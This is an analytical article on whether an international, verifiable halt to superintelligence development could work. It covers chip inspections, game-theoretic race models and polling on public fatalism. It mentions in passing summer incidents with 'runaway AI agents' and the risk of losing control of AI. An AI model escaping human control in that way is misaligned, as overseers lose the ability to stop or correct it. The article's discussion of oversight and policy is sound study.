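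- Scientists who need training chips could use them for declared work in "scientific preserves" under international control.

The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Like the draft treaty, it relies on ASML and TSMC, but it also relies on the German firm Zeiss, the only supplier of the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. It concludes that governments could halt chip production if necessary, and that nobody today could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips.

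Cheating would also take a lot of hardware. Fithian estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September. He said all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Anyone hiding a run of that size would have to persuade the world for months that the chips were being used for something else. His point about paper trails, that businesses report expensive computers to the tax authorities, is less convincing because a government is unlikely to do so for its own secret project.

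The plan has technical gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated making inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warned that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training with little effort, so designers would have to deliberately make future ones bad at training.

Progress in training methods is a bigger threat. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as the draft treaty's commentary assumed, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two after ten years (100,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7). A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers test new methods by training models. The writers in Mint accept that the pause's length would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

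Research is much harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. A country could develop better methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them in larger training runs. Inspectors could use software to scan requests to AI models and flag forbidden research, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so they would need to cover nearly every cluster.

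AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a more intrusive method. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and be allowed to read staff messages, code and records of computer use. They could probably catch forbidden research at a known company, but not at a secret laboratory. Each government would also have to open its best companies to a rival it distrusts. The United States already accuses China of "malicious" efforts to copy its AI systems.

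The blog post *AI breakout time* argues that waiting to pause would make cheating easier, because each new model speeds up work on the next one and a cheat would need less further progress to reach dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats restraint as an option that governments could lose. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, even on small clusters.

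A reporter could therefore fairly write that nobody yet knows how to enforce a ban on AI research, but it would be wrong, for now, to write the same about a ban on training frontier models.

### Would companies break ranks?

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, makes a strong case that voluntary restraint will fail. By her account, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks, but later released Astra even though testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

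Some companies might never join an agreement to stop. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same.

Like the failure of the 2023 letter, this is evidence against voluntary restraint but not against a common rule. OpenAI would have less reason to relax its safeguards if the law bound its rivals too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of AI development through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted government-backed rules that would apply to every company at once and make a slowdown verifiable. Congress could impose such rules on Meta without Zuckerberg's agreement.

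It could not impose them on Alibaba or DeepSeek, so this objection raises the one about China again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* gives this as a reason the race can't slow down, and calls Anthropic's proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Whether that makes the proposal hopeless depends on how one judges earlier arms control.

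### Did the nuclear treaty fail?

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American site, argues that a treaty won't contain AI because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not contain nuclear weapons. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when governments ratified the NPT, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The writer argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread. Most allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, while Pakistan and North Korea were not deterred.

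The count is right, but it doesn't show that the treaty failed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. Judging the treaty requires an estimate of how many countries would have built weapons without it, and the article gives none. The article's point about American protection also supports the opposing view, because if a great power's promises and threats kept dozens of countries from building the bomb, the United States and China acting together might keep smaller countries from building superintelligence.

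The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging in another way, because a single violation could be fatal if campaigners are right about superintelligence. But governments trying to stop nuclear proliferation faced a weapon that already existed and was known to work. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a country that wanted to cheat would have no proven design to copy.

The NPT is also a poor guide to whether the United States and China could restrain each other, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are more relevant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side destroyed an entire class of weapons while the other's inspectors watched. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. So bitter rivals can agree to verified limits and keep them for years, but those limits may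 not last as long as the danger does.

The Washington Free Beacon ends by warning against "unilateral disarmament". The warning fits one proposal it discusses, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, but not a treaty that would bind China too.

### A race with two possible outcomes

A simple game with invented numbers shows why the size of the danger matters. Two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 20 and the other loses 10. If both build, each gains 2. If either builds, both also face a loss of 100 with probability *p*, which lowers each state's average result by 100*p*.

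| A state's choice | Average result if the rival stops | Average result if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, at any *p* | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| Build, at any *p* | 20 − 100*p* | 2 − 100*p* |
| Stop, *p* = 0.05 | 0 | −15 |
| Build, *p* = 0.05 | 15 | −3 |
| Stop, *p* = 0.30 | 0 | −40 |
| Build, *p* = 0.30 | −10 | −28 |

At a 5 per cent risk, each state does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 15 rather than 0 if the rival stops, and −3 rather than −15 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get −3 each, although they would have got 0 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If states are in this position and cannot check on each other, it is accurate to report that they will not stop.

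The incentives change when the risk exceeds 20 per cent. If its rival stops, a state does better to stop too, because building yields 20 − 100*p*, which is then less than 0. If its rival builds, building is still better by 12 at any level of risk, because the danger exists either way and a state that stops alone also falls behind.

At a 30 per cent risk, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to stop. Stopping leaves it 10 better off if the rival stops (0 instead of −10) and 12 worse off if the rival builds (−40 instead of −28). If *q* is the probability that the rival will stop, stopping is the better choice when 10*q* is greater than 12(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be greater than 12/22, or about 55 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, stopping gains 30 if the rival stops and still loses 12 if the rival builds, so a state needs to be only about 29 per cent sure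 that its rival will stop (12/42).

Inspections can help even when the risk is low. Suppose both states have agreed to stop, the risk is 5 per cent, and a state caught cheating gains no head start because its rival begins building too. A state that cheats gets 15 if it is not caught and −3 if it is. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, cheating yields 15 − 18*d* on average. When *d* exceeds about 83 per cent, that is less than the 0 a state gets by keeping the agreement, so each state would do better to keep it. The Mint article makes a similar argument in general terms, that states which deal with each other repeatedly may lose more from a broken agreement than they gain by cheating.

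Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the race in its headline as a prisoner's dilemma, which is the low-risk version, but between companies instead of states. However, the article quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Someone who thinks survival is at stake probably has the incentives of the high-risk version, in which each side would prefer to stop if it expected the other to.

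Judging by their public statements, both governments appear to believe the risk is low. Trump has called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", and Chan's account suggests that Beijing sees no imminent danger either. The game predicts that states with those beliefs will refuse to stop, as these two have, but the prediction changes if their beliefs do. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of his plan, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

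### What a more detailed model adds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model to argue, similarly, that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if the state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

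Their model also has two states that each choose once, but one can be ahead of the other. The value of winning safely is 1, and the cost of a catastrophe is a multiple of that. If a state that races wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If a state that pauses wins, there is none. Depending on the cost of catastrophe and the size of the lead, the states can find themselves in one of four "worlds":

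- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause.
- **Preemption.** Both race, as in the game at a 5 per cent risk.
- **Trust.** Each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the game at 30 per cent.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Suppose that the states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to win. By the paper's formulas, the states are then in the Trust world if a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. If one state's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning, the leader pauses and the follower races when a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. American officials who expect China to exploit a pause fear this outcome, and their fear is reasonable within that range.

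However, "pausing" in this model amounts to slower, perfectly safe development rather than a halt. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually does. This makes pausing more attractive than a halt, from which nobody gains anything. Pausing alone is also worthwhile in some cases, because the careful state might beat the reckless one. In the simple game, stopping alone is never worthwhile, because a single builder is enough to create the danger.

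The difference can change the answer. If the prize is worth 20 and there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe five times as bad as the prize is good, a state in the simple game should build even if its rival stops, because subtracting the expected loss of 15 leaves a gain of 5. At the same risk and roughly the same stakes, two evenly matched states in the paper's model are in the Trust world. The paper therefore makes a better case for slowing down than for the indefinite ban in the draft treaty.

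Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, open letters, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. Little of it shows what Chinese leaders believe, and Trump's "hoax" remark came later. Their mathematics establishes when a moratorium would make sense, but not that governments are getting closer to one.

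### Reports can affect the outcome

At a 5 per cent risk without inspections, news coverage makes no difference, because each state builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. At 30 per cent, the choice depends on that expectation. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will stop gets −16 on average by stopping and −17.2 by building, so it stops. If it is only 40 per cent sure, it gets −24 by stopping and −20.8 by building, so it builds. Its rival then does better to build too. Reports that the other side will never stop could therefore help cause both governments to build, even if both had been willing to stop.

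No one knows how much this happens. Governments have diplomats and intelligence services, so they do not rely on newspapers to find out what a rival intends. Coverage is more likely to matter indirectly, by persuading voters and legislators that negotiations would be a waste of time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China misrepresents China's priorities and has already undermined international cooperation. That is plausible, but the effect of the story would be hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry itself.

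Falsely hopeful reports would also be dangerous. A state that stops because it wrongly expects its rival to stop ends up with −40, the worst result in the table. The safest way to raise each side's confidence is to give it something it can check, so a reporter who describes the two governments' mistrust but not how each could check on the other has left out an important part of the story.

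## Does this coverage leave readers believing that nothing can be done?

Nobody has shown that this coverage leaves readers believing that nothing can be done. Polls find that most Americans would support a pause in AI development, and one finds that most also expect companies to build superhuman AI. Together these findings look like fatalism, but to settle that, researchers would need to ask people whether a halt could work if governments tried one, and few have.

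A reader may fear AI, want governments to halt it, believe that they could and expect that they will, or hold only some of these views. Someone who fears superintelligence and favours a treaty, for example, may be sure that today's American and Chinese leaders will never sign one, yet think that other leaders could. That person is a pessimist, whereas a fatalist fears the danger and believes that nobody can do anything about it.

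### A test of seven real news items

The most direct evidence comes from April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, recruited 350 Americans through the online platform Prolific. It split them into seven groups of 50, gave each group a different news item, and asked everyone the same questions before and after.

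On average, the share saying yes to a six-month pause rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and the share saying no fell from 39 to 27 per cent. The rest said maybe. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22 to 35 per cent. Support for the six-month pause ended highest, at 54 per cent, for the CNN and CNBC items, in which signatories of the letter argued for a pause. Support fell for one of the two Fox News items.

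The Existential Risk Observatory reported the effects on fear separately. The table shows them next to the change in how likely people said they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. All figures are average increases.

| News item | Estimated chance that AI causes human extinction (percentage points) | Concern (0–10 scale) | Likelihood of voting (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
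| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | About 8 | 1.5 | Not given |
| TIME, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| TIME, essay by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 | Not given |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | About 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox News, video of the White House briefing | About 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Yudkowsky's essay, which predicts that everyone will die, raised people's estimates of the risk more than any other item and tied for the largest increase in willingness to vote. This is some evidence that frightening coverage doesn't make people give up, since people who had given up would have less reason to vote. But the essay also proposes government action, so the result doesn't show how people react to a warning without a remedy.

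The Fox News video comes closer to leaving people believing that nothing can be done. It covers the briefing at which the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction. Viewers raised their estimate of the risk by about 8 points but were hardly more willing to vote, as one would expect if the video had frightened them without suggesting that anyone could act.

There are other explanations. Only 62 per cent of that group trusted Fox News at all, compared with more than 80 per cent for CNN, CNBC, *TIME* and *The Economist*. Viewers' concern also rose less than for any other item. The median estimate of the risk barely moved, so a few people whose estimates changed greatly may have pulled up the average.

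The observatory asked people why they opposed a pause, but it charted only the reasons they gave before seeing the news. Its results therefore cannot show whether any news item persuaded people that a pause was impossible.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans who disagreed with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk why they disagreed. Of these, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought different threats were more urgent or that AI was not dangerous yet, and 8.8 per cent thought it would stay under human control. All these answers express doubts about the danger, but the statement did not propose a specific remedy, so respondents had little reason to call one impossible.

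The average 15-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because a percentage from 350 people has a margin of error of only about 5 points. But each outlet's group had only 50 people, which gives a margin of about 14 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14). The true figure for CNN, which scored 54 per cent, could be anywhere from 40 to 68 per cent, and the differences between outlets could easily be due to chance.

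The before-and-after design is a more serious weakness. No comparison group saw an unrelated story, so the observatory cannot separate the effect of the news from that of answering the same questions twice. Some participants probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The observatory also measured only short-term effects, and a commenter on its post pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated.

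The wording of the question matters too. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. Its survey first told respondents that technology leaders disagreed about a pause. In the observatory's test, 24 per cent said yes before seeing any news. The gap between the two results is larger than the average effect of the news items, though the observatory's "maybe" option probably explains part of it.

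### Wanting a pause and expecting one

Later polls also found majorities for a pause. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against. Like most pollsters, Verasight asked what people wanted but not what they thought was possible.

For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in the weeks before the October 2025 statement. Sixty-seven per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23 per cent thought it would be prevented, and the rest were unsure. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary, reported that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe.

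At least 31 per cent of respondents must have both wanted a pause and expected superhuman AI to arrive (67 + 64 − 100). Bryson Gillette described this as "perceived inevitability", but the answers don't show that respondents thought superhuman AI was inevitable. They might expect it because they think Congress is unlikely to act, China would not cooperate or nobody could enforce a ban. They would be fatalists only if they thought no government could overcome these obstacles.

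The poll may also have made development seem more likely. Before answering, respondents read that companies had said they intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow human-level systems within months or even weeks. The institute was also campaigning for a ban.

People who knew more about AI were more pessimistic by one measure of knowledge but not by another. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 77 per cent expected superhuman AI, compared with 54 per cent of the lowest scorers. The highest scorers were also more opposed to developing it under current conditions. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were the most likely to think superhuman AI would be prevented, at 36 per cent. Neither measure shows how much news people had read, so these results can't show how coverage affected them.

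### Do people think governments could do it?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), used a survey that put this question almost directly to 1,099 American adults in mid-2023, asking whether governments have the power to regulate the development of AI. About 52 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 24 per cent were unsure. These shares can be calculated from the average score, 4.84, and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), 2.47, because there were only three possible answers. The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

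In the summer after the pause letter, Americans who thought governments had this power outnumbered those who did not by about two to one. When the survey asked whether governments could effectively enforce regulations on AI development, the average answer was 4.79 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, or mild agreement.

A respondent could have confidence in "regulation" but not in a worldwide halt, believing that Congress can make companies test their models but that nobody can stop a Chinese laboratory. The survey also asked whether people supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, but not whether they thought it was achievable. The average was 4.64 out of 7, again mild agreement.

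Its results give little sign that coverage or fear had destroyed confidence in government. People who more often used AI or encountered news and stories about it had somewhat more confidence in governments' ability to handle AI (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who saw more risk had slightly less confidence (a correlation of −0.12). However, the exposure measure combines using AI with reading about it, the confidence measure includes a question about general trust, and neither correlation shows causation.

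Polls from 2026 show more discontent but did not include the same question. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. People who say this presumably think the government could do more, so their answer is weak evidence against fatalism.

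Fewer people expect that the government *will* do more. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities in every age group doubted it would, as did most Democrats and independents, while Republicans were split. The question is about what people expect the government to do, and "used appropriately" could refer to chatbots in schools as easily as to superintelligence.

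Most Americans may also want weaker limits than the campaigners do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published after Amodei's September call for pacing, reported that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pollster who asks only about support for a ban could not distinguish people who reject it because they want AI's benefits from people who think nothing can be done.

Fear of extinction is common but not the majority view. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of it. So at most roughly a third of people could be fatalistic about extinction specifically, unless many who see a lower risk still take it seriously.

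The public does not share Washington's preoccupation with the AI race either. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only about four in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Associated Press report on the poll in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

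Two worried people quoted in that report responded differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". His answer is close to fatalism, although he didn't say that governments can't control AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, blamed people who could choose differently. She was frustrated that President Trump would not regulate AI companies, and she rejected the argument that Americans must do something because China is doing it.

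### Attention without action

Americans have become more aware of the danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found that about a third of the 300 people surveyed in 2026 named AI when asked to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022 and 24 per cent in December 2025. The rise since December is probably real, because it exceeds the margin of error of about 7 points for a difference between two surveys of that size. The observatory suspects that the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents, and the news about them, contributed to it. It expects greater awareness to make regulation more likely, but that depends on whether people who are aware of the danger also think regulation would help.

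*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has the same gap. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to Harvard in March to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

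People were told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the estimate of 70 per cent reflects how dangerous they thought AI would be if nobody stopped it, and isn't necessarily fatalistic. The audience's growing wish to make the risk a priority suggests that the lecture did not leave them resigned. But they had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, one of the researchers was the speaker, and nobody asked them whether a treaty could work.

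*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), proposes three psychological reasons why years of warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons do not include a belief that nothing can be done.

In October 2025, the team showed 1,063 Americans repeated sets of four short messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. This method only ranks messages against one another, so an extinction warning could come last and still persuade some people. This may be why the result looks so different from the 2023 test, in which extinction warnings increased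 support for a pause.

Some of the team's other findings do suggest that people feel powerless. In their earlier research in five countries, respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely thought of political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but hearing about more familiar dangers would not by itself persuade these people that politics could help.

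### What research on climate news suggests

Researchers have studied the effects of frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which predicts when fear leads to action. According to the model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore the message if it isn't. If it is, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to control the danger if they believe both, but if they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the message.

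By this account, a story that presents superintelligence as deadly and a treaty as hopeless should lead readers to deny the danger, which is different from fatalism. A reader who copes by deciding that the experts are exaggerating would look unworried in a poll, so counting only fatalists could miss much of the harm.

The evidence supports only part of the model. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 papers on frightening messages. The messages were generally persuasive, and more so when they told people the recommended action would work. The team found no conditions under which they backfired. Leaving out the remedy may therefore make a warning less persuasive without making readers give up.

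Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart applied these ideas to climate news and reported in 2014 that American television networks rarely discussed the effects of climate change and possible actions in the same broadcast. Coverage of the AI proposals has a similar gap, because most news reports on the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement gave the warning and the demand without explaining how the demand could be carried out.

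In an experiment published in 2018, Feldman and Hart gave Americans news texts and images about either the causes and effects of climate change or actions to address it. The texts about action made people more hopeful, less afraid and less angry. Hope and fear each increased support for climate policies. A story about a remedy could therefore raise support by increasing hope and lower it by reducing fear, so a researcher who measured only support might wrongly conclude that the story had no effect.

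Their work on political messages also distinguishes three beliefs that matter for an AI treaty: that ordinary people can take part in politics, that officials will respond to them, and that the policy would solve the problem. Theusch seems to lack the first. A reader who thinks Trump will never negotiate lacks the second, and one who thinks a hidden data centre would defeat any treaty lacks the third. A description of chip inspections addresses only the third belief.

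The climate results may not carry over to AI. A reporter can show readers a working wind farm, but nobody has enforced a halt to AI training. Achieving half of a planned cut in emissions still reduces warming, whereas a ban on superintelligence that stops half the developers may achieve very little. People can also change their own energy use, while the main remedy for an AI race is an agreement between governments. But after decades of argument, many Americans have fixed opinions about climate change. Fewer have heard of a plan to verify an AI treaty, so a good description of one might change more minds.

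### The missing experiment

Experiments on AI messages have mostly measured support for regulation. For example, Bullock and colleagues report that Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) also studied views on regulation. None of the studies described above gave people the same AI warning with and without a workable remedy.

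Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would write a news report about the danger of superintelligence and a call to ban it. One version would include a paragraph on how inspectors could track AI chips and check what data centres were running. The other would instead include an equally long paragraph about who signed the call, a subject many of the October 2025 reports covered. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

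The researchers would then ask people separately how dangerous they think superintelligence is, whether they support a ban, whether they expect one, and whether a ban could work if the United States and China both tried. They would count as fatalists those who rate the danger as high and say that nothing could work.

Small groups would not be enough. Suppose about half of readers think a ban could work, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each version then needs about 1,570 readers:

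2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The two versions together need about 3,140 people. By the same formula, two groups of 50, the size the observatory used in 2023, would reliably reveal only differences of about 28 points or more.

Comparing the two versions would show whether describing a mechanism matters, but not whether ordinary coverage makes people fatalistic. Testing that would require a third group of 1,570 people to read an unrelated story. If people who read the warning without a mechanism were no more fatalistic than this group, the warning would not be the cause of their fatalism. To test the effect of the stories that count as *naive*, a fourth version could describe the mechanism and then end with an unanswered objection, such as that China would never agree.

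Even a large experiment would measure only the effect of one article. People who have read for years that AI's arrival is inevitable may not change their minds after one paragraph about inspectors, and those who do may soon change them back. Researchers could check whether the change lasts by asking the same questions again a few weeks later. To study the effect of years of coverage, they would have to follow the same people for that long and record what they read.
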